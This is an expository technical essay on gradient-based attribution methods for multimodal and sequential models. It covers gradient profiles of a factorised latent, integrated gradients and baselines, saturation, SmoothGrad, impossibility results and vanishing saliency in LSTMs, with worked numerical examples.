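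Models can also draw on additional information, such as labels or several views of the same event. The Multimodal Factorization Model has both, and they help it separate shared from private content. If the model mixed sentiment with the private voice code, the voice decoder could undo the mixing because it receives both codes. The predictor and the face decoder could not, because each receives only one of the two mixed codes. Mixing shared and private content therefore makes predictions worse, but mixing entries within the shared code does not.

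This second kind of mixing does not change a profile taken with respect to the whole code, because rotating the entries leaves their sum of squares the same. It does mean that we cannot read the profile for a single entry as that of "the sentiment entry". Extra content in f, however, affects the full profile directly.

Tsai and colleagues measured how strongly the generated sequences, averaged over time, depend on f compared with the private factors, using a statistical measure of dependence. For the sentiment corpus, the ratio was 0.307 for words, 0.107 for voice and 0.030 for the face, so the private factors account for far more of the generated clip than f does, especially for the face. For a corpus of speaker traits such as confidence, the ratios were close to 1 (between 0.898 and 1.090). They take the higher ratio for words in the sentiment corpus as a sign that words are the most informative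 modality for predicting sentiment. But the ratio, like the profile, describes the generated words and does not show what f contains.

The experiment with missing modalities bears more directly on what the model uses. Accuracy at telling positive from negative clips fell from 78.1% to 62.0% without words, to 74.3% without voice and to 76.4% without the face. The three modalities rank in the same order as before, so the two directions happen to agree for whole modalities. This is reassuring, but agreement is much easier to get for three modalities averaged over a corpus than for a dozen time steps in one clip.

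To find out what f contains, one can train small models, called probes, to predict other things from it. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents software that splits multimodal representations into a shared part and a private part for each modality, and tests each part separately. On simulated data with known factors, labels that belonged to both modalities were concentrated in the shared part, while probes recovered the labels of a single modality best from its private part. In heart traces and heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health database, biological sex was most clearly visible in the shared part, as expected, because it affects both kinds of recording.

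These results show that a useful separation is possible, but not that it is complete. Even if the private part predicts a label best, the shared part may still contain some information about it. For the heart data, nobody knows the true separation. The equivalent test for sentiment would be to predict the speaker, the topic or the microphone from f. If a probe can identify many of the corpus's 89 speakers, a peak in the profile might reflect the speaker's identity as much as their opinion of the film.

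### When the generated clip is a poor copy

The profile describes the generated sequence, but people read it as describing the recorded one. That reading requires the two sequences to be similar at the moments being interpreted. In the invented clip, the recorded pitch falls by 24 Hz from "this" to "different", and the decoder reproduces the fall but shrinks it to 17 Hz. If the decoder had generated a flat line instead, we could learn little about the real fall in pitch from a peak at "different".

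Tsai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that their model reconstructs specific words. The reconstruction error for words was 0.0391 with all modalities present and 0.0403, only 3% higher, when the model had to generate the words without having received them. The error rose by 22% for the voice and 18% for the face. Tsai and colleagues present these small increases as evidence that the model copes well with missing data. But voice and face measurements averaged over a word are unlikely to reveal which word it was, so a decoder that does almost as well without the words is probably generating rather generic word vectors in both cases.

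This matters for the one published profile, which rises at the words "very profound and deep". If the vectors generated at those positions don't resemble "profound" or "deep", the peak shows that f affects the decoder's output there, but not that f affects the generation of those particular words. A simple way to check is to look up which real words lie closest to the generated vectors. Plotting the reconstruction error for each time step beside the profile would also help, as would disregarding peaks where the decoder does no better than generating the channel's average.

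A good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that f and the private factor together produce the right values. The derivative with respect to f depends on how much the decoder relies on each factor, and this can differ between two decoders with equally good reconstructions.

### From the factor back to the recording

Anyone who wants to explain f itself can go in the opposite direction and attribute it to the recorded time steps. The difficulty is that f has several entries, while most attribution methods explain a single number. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by comparing the factor of a changed clip with the factor of the original. Let f(x) be the factor of the original clip x and f(x′) that of any other input x′. They define the score:

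g(x′) = f₁(x) f₁(x′) + f₂(x) f₂(x′) + …

The values for the original clip stay fixed and act as weights. For f(x) = (−0.8, 0.3), the score is −0.8 times the first entry of f for the new input plus 0.3 times the second. The score is a single number, so it works with methods such as integrated gradients.

If the chosen method divides a prediction completely among the inputs, the new scores add up to the squared length of f(x), apart from a constant that depends on the baseline. For the clip, if f is zero at the baseline, the total is 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73.

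In the noise example, the method ranks x₁ and x₂ in the opposite order to the profile. For a recording with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the estimate of f is 0.833, of which x₁ supplies 0.167 and x₂ supplies 0.667. Multiplying both by 0.833 gives scores of 0.139 and 0.556. The method therefore scores x₂ four times as high as x₁, the reverse of the profile's four-to-one ratio.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on three models, including one that compresses and reconstructs heart traces with LSTMs, the type of network that Tsai and colleagues also use. When they replaced the highest-scoring time steps with baseline values, the latent vector moved considerably further than when they replaced random steps. Integrated gradients performed best for all three models. So the scores identify parts of the recording that the encoder relies on.

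Label-free attributions explain the whole factor, not just the part that matters for sentiment. An entry with a large value gets a large weight even if the predictor ignores it. Rescaling an entry also changes the scores, as it does with the profile. When a model has a predictor, attributing the rating directly avoids both problems. Label-free attributions are more useful for finding out what else the encoder put into f.

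In another of their experiments, encoders trained for different purposes relied on different parts of the same images. For handwritten digits, they compared a classifier with networks trained to reconstruct, denoise or complete the image. The correlation between any two networks' maps was between 0.31 and 0.44. An encoder that serves both reconstruction and prediction, like the one that produces f, may therefore use some moments mainly for reconstruction.

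Even if the factors were separated more strictly, their maps might still overlap. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 models on each of two image datasets, varying the pressure on the latent entries to represent different properties. More pressure made the maps of different entries slightly less alike for handwritten digits (rank correlation −0.15) but more alike for simple shapes (0.43). They explain the second result by noting that an encoder can find both the position and the size of a shape from its edges. An emphatic word in a review could likewise reveal both the speaker's opinion and her usual way of talking, so overlapping maps for f and a private factor would not prove that the model has mixed the two factors.

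## Does a large gradient mean a large contribution?

Even a large input gradient does not necessarily mean a large contribution. The gradient can be zero at the word that determined the rating and large at a word that contributed nothing.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one input:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output y equals x until x reaches 1, and then it stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0. But y is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0, x contributed 1, which is the whole output.

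Suppose x measures how positive a word is. If a reviewer calls a film a "masterpiece" (x = 2), the model gives its highest rating. A more positive word would not raise the rating, so the gradient is 0. If another reviewer calls it "fine" (x = 0.5), the gradient is 1 and the contribution is 0.5. Ranking the words by gradient puts "fine" above "masterpiece", although "masterpiece" contributed twice as much.

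Real networks usually flatten out gradually. The LSTMs in Tsai and colleagues' model use tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.01 at an input of 3. The decoder also uses tanh, so saturation can shrink the gradient profile too. If f has pushed the decoder's state close to its limit at "different", the profile there can be almost zero even though f affected that moment more than any other.

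Saturation in the last stage of a model is less harmful. When a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 99%, the slope of its last stage is about 25 times smaller than at 50%. This shrinks the gradients of all time steps by the same factor, so their ranking within the clip stays the same, but their sizes are no longer comparable with those from another clip.

### From gradient times input to integrated gradients

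A common first fix is to multiply the gradient by the input's value. This works for linear models, but it doesn't solve saturation, because an input of 2 with a gradient of 0 still scores 0. It can also overshoot the output. For y = x² at x = 3, the product is 3 × 6 = 18, but y is 9. For s = u × v with u = 2 and v = 5, each input scores 10, so the scores add up to 20, but s is 10.

The product also depends on where an input's scale places zero. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) cites earlier work in which adding a constant to the input data had no effect on the model but made many attribution methods give wrong results. For example, if y = 3x and x = 2, the product is 3 × 2 = 6. If the software stores x + 10 and the model begins by subtracting 10, the gradient is still 3, but the product is now 3 × 12 = 36. This could affect the pitch row of a clip,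 since one developer might store pitch in hertz and another as a deviation from the speaker's average.

Integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, averages the gradient over a straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, i is one cell of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

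The scores always add up to the change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. This holds because the path can be divided into many tiny steps. In each step, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times the distance that input moves. Adding up the steps gives the total change in output, and each input's share of that total is its score. For s = u × v with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs score 5, and their sum, 10, equals the change in output.

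Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the score in the saturation example would be 0.8 instead of 1.

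Completeness allows an even simpler fix for the gradient profile. We can measure the contribution of the whole factor f to each generated time step without gradients. We decode the clip once with its actual f and once with a baseline f, keep the private factors fixed, and subtract the second output from the first. A natural baseline is the f that the model computes from a code of zeros, because zero is the centre of the distribution that prior matching imposes on the codes. The difference includes the effect of saturation and keeps the sign of the contribution. We need integrated gradients only to divide this contribution among the entries of f.

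### The baseline decides who gets the credit

In the saturation example, "masterpiece" scores 0 if the baseline is 1 instead of 0, because the output is 1 along the whole path. With a baseline of −1, it scores 2. All three scores are correct, but each measures the word against a different baseline. The score with a baseline of 0 measures what "masterpiece" adds compared with a neutral word, and the score with a baseline of 1 measures what it adds compared with a word that is already positive enough for the top rating.

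Changing the baseline can also move credit from one input to another. Let s = u × v again, where u is the emphasis on the word "really" and v is a smile. With neither in the baseline, each scores 5. If the baseline has the smile but no emphasis, (0, 5), "really" scores 10 and the smile scores 0. If it has the emphasis but no smile, (2, 0), the smile scores 10 and "really" scores 0. A report that gives the smile's score without the baseline is therefore incomplete.

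Complete methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over all orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

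Sundararajan and colleagues admit that their baseline for text, a vector of zeros, isn't a valid input. The points between zero and "masterpiece" don't correspond to words either, so part of the score comes from inputs that the model never saw in training. Zeros can also be a poor baseline for other signals, because any cell that equals its baseline scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if a photograph stores black as 0, multiplying gradients by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

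Integrated gradients can still give weight to inputs that only cancel interference, such as the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both plain and integrated gradients among the methods that give weight to variables with no statistical link to the target.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace baseline sensitivity and disagreement between methods to each method's assumptions. They argue that scores are meaningful only relative to these assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. To interpret a clip's scores, a reader would need at least the baseline for each of the three tables, since zero means something different for a word vector, a pitch and a raised lip corner.

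### What squaring loses

Squaring an input gradient discards its sign, as it does in the gradient profile. Suppose the gradient of the rating is +2 for vocal energy at "wonderful" and −2 for brow lowering at "different". Both score 4, so a listener might reasonably assume that both moments support the prediction.

The sign of the gradient gives the direction the output would move if x increased, but the direction of x's contribution also depends on whether x is above or below its baseline. For y = 3x, the gradient is +3 everywhere, yet with a baseline of 0, x contributes +6 at x = 2 and −6 at x = −2. Integrated gradients combine the gradient with the input's difference from its baseline.

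Smilkov and colleagues found that taking the absolute value of the gradients gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. The gradients on a dark ball against a bright background have the opposite sign from those on a bright ball against a dark background. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. It also seems informative for smiles and frowns in sentiment analysis, but it is more ambiguous for loudness, because people can be loud in praise or in anger.

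### Noisy gradients

A function can look smooth even when its gradient fluctuates rapidly. For example, y = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from y = x by more than 0.001, but its gradient, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2 as x changes by about 0.003.

Smilkov and colleagues found similar swings in an image classifier. They moved from one photograph to a slightly noisier copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

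smoothed gradient = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise

In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is wide enough to cover several swings. The average over 50 draws is then close to 1, the slope of the underlying line, with a typical error of 0.1.

They got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 draws. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain or integrated gradients. They judged by eye, so the result concerns how plausible the maps look. They also acknowledge that the network might really use the scattered pixels in a noisy map, in which case smoothing would hide that.

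Smoothing does little to correct for saturation. In the saturation example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the input below the bend at x = 1 in only 2.3% of draws, so the smoothed gradient is 0.023 instead of 0. The noise also has to suit each table in a clip, because a pitch raised by 10 Hz is still a possible pitch, but a word vector with added noise usually doesn't correspond to any word.

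When smoothing a gradient profile, it matters whether one averages or squares first. For a gradient of 1 + cos(1000x), averaging and then squaring gives about 1, while squaring and then averaging gives 1.5, because the oscillations no longer cancel. At a time step with no underlying slope, where the gradient is just cos(1000x), averaging first gives about 0 and squaring first gives 0.5.

Neither smoothing nor integration was clearly better than the plain gradient at finding the informative cells in Ismail and colleagues' synthetic time series. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did.

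### Different gradients, same probabilities

Many classifiers compute a score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Only differences between scores affect the result. Suppose the score for "positive" is 2a + b, where a and b are numbers from two different words, and the score for "negative" is 0. Adding 10b to both scores leaves the difference at 2a + b, so every probability stays the same. But the gradient of the "positive" score changes from (2, 1) to (2, 11), and the second word now seems far more important than the first.

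Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can add the same differentiable function, whatever it is, to all the class scores without changing any prediction, and so give the gradient of a score almost any shape. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* shows how someone could modify a model to exploit the same weakness in Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights regions of an image.

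The result doesn't apply to gradients of the difference between two class scores, because the added function cancels, or to gradients of the probabilities. It also doesn't apply to a model that outputs a single sentiment rating, like those trained on the corpus of film reviews, because any change to that rating changes the prediction.

Srinivas and Fleuret make a weaker version of the argument for those cases. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, barely changes its values but can change its gradient a lot, as in the sine example above. The same would be true of a rating. Smoothing is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of ripples, but it can't undo a shift such as 10b, which is already smooth.

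If these gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they so often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the class scores also contain an implicit model of what each class looks like. The gradient would then show which changes make an input more typical of its class, and not necessarily which features the classifier uses to tell classes apart, a distinction similar to the one between a pattern and a filter.

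They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an ordinary network, one whose implicit model fitted the data better, one whose implicit model fitted worse, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked least relevant and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The better-fitting network and the one with the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the worse-fitting one kept the least.

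These networks might be more robust to damaged images, so the researchers also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove from images given to the ordinary network. The maps from the better-fitting and penalised networks beat the ordinary network's own maps. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network's gradient is the best guide to how that network decides. The researchers advise against using gradients of class scores for explanation. For anyone who does use them, they recommend a network trained in one of these two ways. In their main experiments, such training lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% for the better-fitting network and to 76.6% for the penalised one.

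Attribution maps can also vary between models that nobody has tampered with. *Signal or noise?* compares heart-trace classifiers that differ only in the random seed used for training. All were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. The paper treats this as a violation of implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that equivalent networks get equal attributions. But that requirement applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a heartbeat, in which case their maps should differ.

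### When attributions are no better than guessing

Completeness makes integrated gradients attractive, but it also limits what they can reveal. Consider two models, both with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

Model A: y = 0.5x

Model B: y = 1.5x − 2 max(0, x − 1)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x scores 1 in each. But at x = 2, Model A is rising, while Model B has peaked at x = 1 and is falling. Slightly raising x would therefore raise the output of A but not of B, and this difference can't be told from the score. Someone who predicts an increase with probability p whenever the score is 1 will be right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, so on average across the two models, the predictions are no better than a coin toss.

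*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows more generally that conclusions about a model's behaviour drawn from attribution scores can be no better than random guesses. The result applies to methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The result also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, so that it contains pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but linear models don't.

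The theorem applies to tasks people use attributions for, including describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it shouldn't rely on, and advising someone how to change a decision. For the developer worried about microphone hiss, the rating might rise with a little hiss and fall back with more. Hiss can then score 0 at a level where the model is very sensitive to it. Conversely, x scores 1 in the saturation example, although small changes to it have no effect.

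The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is 0.5 for Model A and −0.5 for Model B, which correctly describes how each output responds to a slight increase in x. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves describe a task on which the plain gradient always succeeds. But the gradient is misleading about the effect of removing x altogether. For Model B, extending the slope of −0.5 back to x = 0 predicts that the output would rise by 1, but it would actually fall by 1. Integrated gradients give the correct effect of removing x.

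The theorem covers a whole class of models, and training may rarely produce pairs like A and B, but this has to be shown for the model in question. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence of explanation methods. It accepts many criticisms of them as guidance for research but objects to "explainability perfectionism", the refusal to use a method until someone has perfectly defined what it measures. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) is more critical, arguing that guarantees exist for simple cases, where people hardly need explanations, and are of little use for deep networks.

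Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform many more complex attribution methods. For a 12-word clip, replacing each word's column in each of the three tables with a baseline takes only 36 extra predictions. Gradients save much more computation when a user wants a score for each of the thousands of cells.

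### Signed scores in language and vision-language models

In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that integrated gradients can be informative in much larger networks. They worked with language models and with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. For each prompt, they attributed the log-probability of a preferred answer, such as a truthful one, minus that of a dispreferred answer. Adding the same function to all of a model's class scores would leave this difference unchanged, so Srinivas and Fleuret's first objection doesn't apply.

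Each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) received one signed score. The researchers removed tokens in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness. Removing tokens with strongly positive scores reduced the preference for the truthful answer, and removing those with strongly negative scores increased it substantially. Squaring the scores would have put both kinds of token in one group, and their effects would have partly cancelled.

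This is good evidence that the signs were right for groups of tokens in trained models, where the theorem allows for failure but doesn't predict it. The test favours integrated gradients, though, because they measure change relative to a baseline, and removing tokens measures much the same change. The test can't show whether the scores predict the effect of a slight rewording.

The researchers then used the scores to change the models' behaviour. With 50 examples per dataset, they replaced the three most positive or three most negative tokens in each example with baselines and recorded how the network's activations shifted. They extracted the main direction of these shifts and used it to adjust the activations while the model answered. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 13.22% for the Llama model, and the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a vision-language model, fell from 0.624 to 0.514. On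 MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama model lost 0.12%, compared with 17.78% under an earlier steering method.

The steering results are weaker evidence about individual scores than the removal test, because they also depend on how the researchers combined the shifts and how strongly they applied them. The language experiments used only five points on the path from baseline to input, which may be enough to identify three influential tokens even if it is too few to measure how much each one contributed.

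## Why do gradients misplace importance in time?

A network that reads a clip one word at a time carries information from each word through all the later steps before it predicts a rating. The derivative for the first word therefore passes through more steps than the derivative for the last word, and it can shrink or grow at each step. As a result, a word's importance score depends partly on its position.

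### How early steps lose their gradient

Consider a network whose memory is a single number h, which it updates at every time step:

h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + x(t)

After 50 steps, the model predicts from h(50). By the chain rule, the derivative of h(50) with respect to x(1) is the product of 49 step-to-step derivatives, each equal to 0.9, or about 0.006. The derivative with respect to x(50) is 1, which is about 175 times larger. Squaring both derivatives increases that ratio to about 30,000.

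Small changes in the factor per step have a large effect on the bias. After 49 steps, a factor of 0.99 leaves 0.61, while a factor of 1.1 gives 107, so the first step would dominate instead. The bias also depends on sequence length. Over the 12 words of an average segment in the sentiment corpus, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.31, a moderate bias, but a factor of 0.5 leaves only 0.0005.

In this network, the small gradient is not a mistake. The network is linear, so x(1) really does have 0.006 times the influence of x(50), and replacing it with 0 would hardly change the prediction. The gradient misleads only if it vanishes while the network still remembers the early word. That can happen with a different update rule:

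h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1) + x(t))

Let h start at 0, and let x(1) = 1 and all later inputs be 0. The memory h goes to 0.76, then 0.98, and settles at 0.995. With x(1) = −1, it settles at −0.995. At step 50, the sign of h still shows whether the first word was positive or negative. But tanh has saturated. It is almost flat there, so each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.03, and after 49 steps the derivative with respect to x(1) is below 10⁻⁷⁰. The last word contributed nothing to h, yet its derivative is 0.01, the largest in the map.

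### What happens in an LSTM

LSTMs have a separate cell state to help them remember for longer. At every step, a forget gate with a value between 0 and 1 sets how much of the cell state to keep, and an output gate sets how much of it to pass on.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gradient still fades in LSTMs. Once the terms that contain the network's weights have died out, their formula multiplies the gradient at each step by the forget gate, the output gate and the slope of tanh at the cell state. With a forget gate of 0.9, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell state of 1, the product is 0.19. This overstates the decay, because only the forget gates multiply from step to step along the cell state, while the other two factors apply once, at the end. An LSTM with forget gates close to 1 could in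 principle preserve the gradient over many steps, so whether it fades in practice has to be checked in trained networks.

To find out, they generated noise with 100 time steps and 100 channels. They added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the block distinguished the classes. They placed the block in the first 30 steps, in steps 30 to 70 or in the last 30. They then compared the gradient map with the input, using an overlap score from 0 to 1.

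| Network | Early block: accuracy, overlap | Middle block: accuracy, overlap | Late block: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

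The middle block is the most informative case. With the early block, the plain LSTM was close to guessing, so its map had no useful steps to highlight. With the middle block, it classified 98.6% of examples correctly and must have used steps 30 to 70, because everything else was noise. Yet its map highlighted only the last few steps.

The maps themselves are better evidence than the overlap scores that the LSTM's gradient was in the wrong place. The paper's overlap formula compares the map with the absolute values of the input, including the noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. A map with the right shape but very small values would score close to 0.

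Surprisingly, the maps remained very poor with max pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value that each unit of the network reaches at any step, which gives every step a potential shortcut to the output. But the derivative of a maximum is 1 for the step with the largest value and 0 for all the others, which may be why the maps did not improve much.

Ismail and colleagues also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest periods alone could not identify the task. Yet more than 70% of the cells in the top tenth of the LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the cells that a network with input-cell attention ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the plain LSTM relied on parts of the recording that its own gradient had ranked too low. (Removing cells has problems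 of its own as a test, but they are unlikely to explain this comparison, because both removals used the same network.)

### A direct path to every word

Ismail and colleagues' remedy is input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted average of all the words so far instead of only the current word, and a small additional network computes the weights. If the first word has a weight of 0.1 at step 50, its influence reaches the output through a single factor of 0.1, in addition to the long route with its 49 factors.

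This works well only if attention operates throughout the sequence. When the researchers applied it only in the last 10 steps, the highlighting reached further back but still faded. They also tested the networks on images of handwritten digits, read row by row from top to bottom. The plain LSTM's maps faded towards the top of the digit, while the maps with input-cell attention highlighted strokes at any height.

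Input-cell attention sometimes produced a better map but a less accurate model. On a dataset in which the block's position varied between examples, the network with input-cell attention reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for ordinary self-attention. A more fundamental problem is that adding input-cell attention creates a new model, and the map explains that model rather than the original. Replacing words with a baseline and rerunning the model is a safer way to explain an existing LSTM.

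### Positional bias in a decoder

The gradient profile has a similar problem in the opposite direction, because the decoder starts from the factor and works forwards. Suppose the factor f sets only the decoder's first state:

h(1) = f, and then h(t) = 0.9h(t−1)

The derivative with respect to f is 0.9 at step 2, 0.81 at step 3 and so on. The profile uses the squares of these derivatives and falls from 1 at step 1 to 0.10 at step 12 and 0.02 at step 20, so early words will appear to matter most in every clip.

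If f enters at every step instead, the bias reverses:

h(t) = 0.9h(t−1) + f, starting from h(0) = 0

Now the derivative is 1 at step 1, 1.9 at step 2 and 2.71 at step 3, because each step adds a new effect of f to what remains of the earlier ones. By step 20 it is about 8.8, and the profile has risen from 1 to 77. The words in this example are all identical, so the late ones score higher only because f has had more time to accumulate.

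A decoder's memory can also spread a real peak over later steps. Suppose f enters only at step 5, because only that word expresses sentiment. The profile is 1 at step 5, but still 0.81 at step 6 and 0.53 at step 8. A neutral word that follows an emotional one can therefore get most of the emotional word's score.

In describing the Multimodal Factorization Model, Tsai and colleagues do not say whether the factor enters the LSTM decoders once or at every step, so it is unclear whether their published profile is biased towards early or late words. For this type of decoder they cite a 2014 paper by Cho and others, whose decoder receives the summary of the input at every step, but Tsai and colleagues may not have adopted that detail.

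Averaging the profiles of many clips at each position measures the bias. Subtracting this average from a single clip's profile shows where that clip differs from the norm. In the linear examples above, every clip has the same profile, so the difference is 0 everywhere, which is correct because no word stands out.

Real profiles vary more at some positions than at others. Suppose the average is 4 at step 2 and 50 at step 12, and one clip has 8 and 54. Subtracting the average leaves 4 at both steps. But if clips typically deviate by 2 at step 2 and by 10 at step 12, the rise at step 2 is twice the usual deviation, while the rise at step 12 is less than half of it. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation at that position accounts for this.

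Subtracting the average can remove a real pattern along with the bias. If reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end, for example, late words really do express more sentiment. The correction also doesn't fix smearing, because the trail behind a peak moves with the peak. It is best suited to finding what is unusual about one clip, and the uncorrected average should be shown next to the corrected result.

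### The right moment but the wrong channel

When each time step has many channels, the task is to find the right channels as well as the right steps. Ismail and colleagues tested both in their 2020 benchmark of 70 synthetic datasets, which combines ten arrangements of informative cells with seven kinds of background, such as plain noise and noisy sine waves. Every example has 50 time steps and 50 channels. In some arrangements more than 35% of the cells are informative, and in others fewer than 5%.

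They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM; an LSTM with input-cell attention; a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides short filters along the sequence; and a transformer, which uses attention to connect any two time steps. They compared a random ranking with ten saliency methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and methods that replace or shuffle inputs. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

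The methods often identified the informative time steps, but could not identify the informative channels at those steps. When one channel had a high score, almost all the others at the same step did too. For a clip, the map would correctly highlight "different", but it would mark pitch, energy and every face measurement there, even if only the frown was useful. For LSTMs, removing the highest-scoring cells affected accuracy about as much as removing cells at random.

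This may happen partly because such networks reuse their weights at every word. For example, a recurrent network with one unit of memory might multiply pitch by 2 and brow lowering by 3 at every word. Its gradient at each word is then (2, 3) times some number for that word. If pitch is informative only at "movie" and brow lowering only at "different", the map will still highlight both channels at both words. The map is faithful to the network, which would respond to a frown at "movie" if there were one, but it doesn't show which cells are informative.

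A network with more units can produce more varied maps, because its map is a sum of such patterns. Reused weights therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Ismail and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. They found that the arrangement of the data matters. When they treated the whole table as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network, the maps highlighted the right cells. A TCN also gave clear maps when they joined all the channels into one long series, but its maps became hard to interpret with two or more parallel channels. They warn against treating every time series as an image, since this often makes the predictions worse.

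The benchmark compares the maps with the cells that contain the planted signal, which may not be the cells a network uses. If 20 channels carry the same information, a network can be accurate using only three of them, and a faithful map would leave out the other 17. This could explain why a map highlights too few channels, but not why the maps highlighted too many.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

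To separate the two questions, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works on top of any existing method:

1. Compute the ordinary saliency map.
2. Set all channels at one time step to 0, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is the score of that time step. Repeat for every step.
3. At each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to 0 and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The total is the channel's score.
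4. Multiply the time step's score by the channel's score to get the final score of the cell.

Suppose a plain gradient map for a three-step clip gives pitch 1.0 and energy 0.9 at step 2, so it barely distinguishes them. Masking each step in turn changes the map by 0.2, 3.0 and 0.4. With a threshold of 1, only step 2 remains. Masking pitch there changes the map by 2.0, and masking energy changes it by 0.1. Multiplying these changes by the step's 3.0 gives final scores of 6.0 for pitch and 0.3 for energy, and every other cell scores 0.

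The researchers report results for the TCN on two of the arrangements. In Middle Box, the informative cells form a block in the middle of every example, and in Moving Box, the block's position varies. They score the maps by the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a map's highlighted weight that falls on informative cells, and recall is the share of the informative cells' weight that the map highlights.

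| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Plain gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improved the plain gradient by about a fifth on Middle Box and by almost half on Moving Box. The rescaled gradient also beat DeepSHAP, which compares the network's activations with those for a set of baselines, but by a smaller margin. The resulting map is still far from reliable. More than 35% of the cells in Middle Box are informative, so even a random map would put over a third of its weight on them. Rescaling also visibly improved the maps from most of the other methods, but not those from SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which both add noise to the input.

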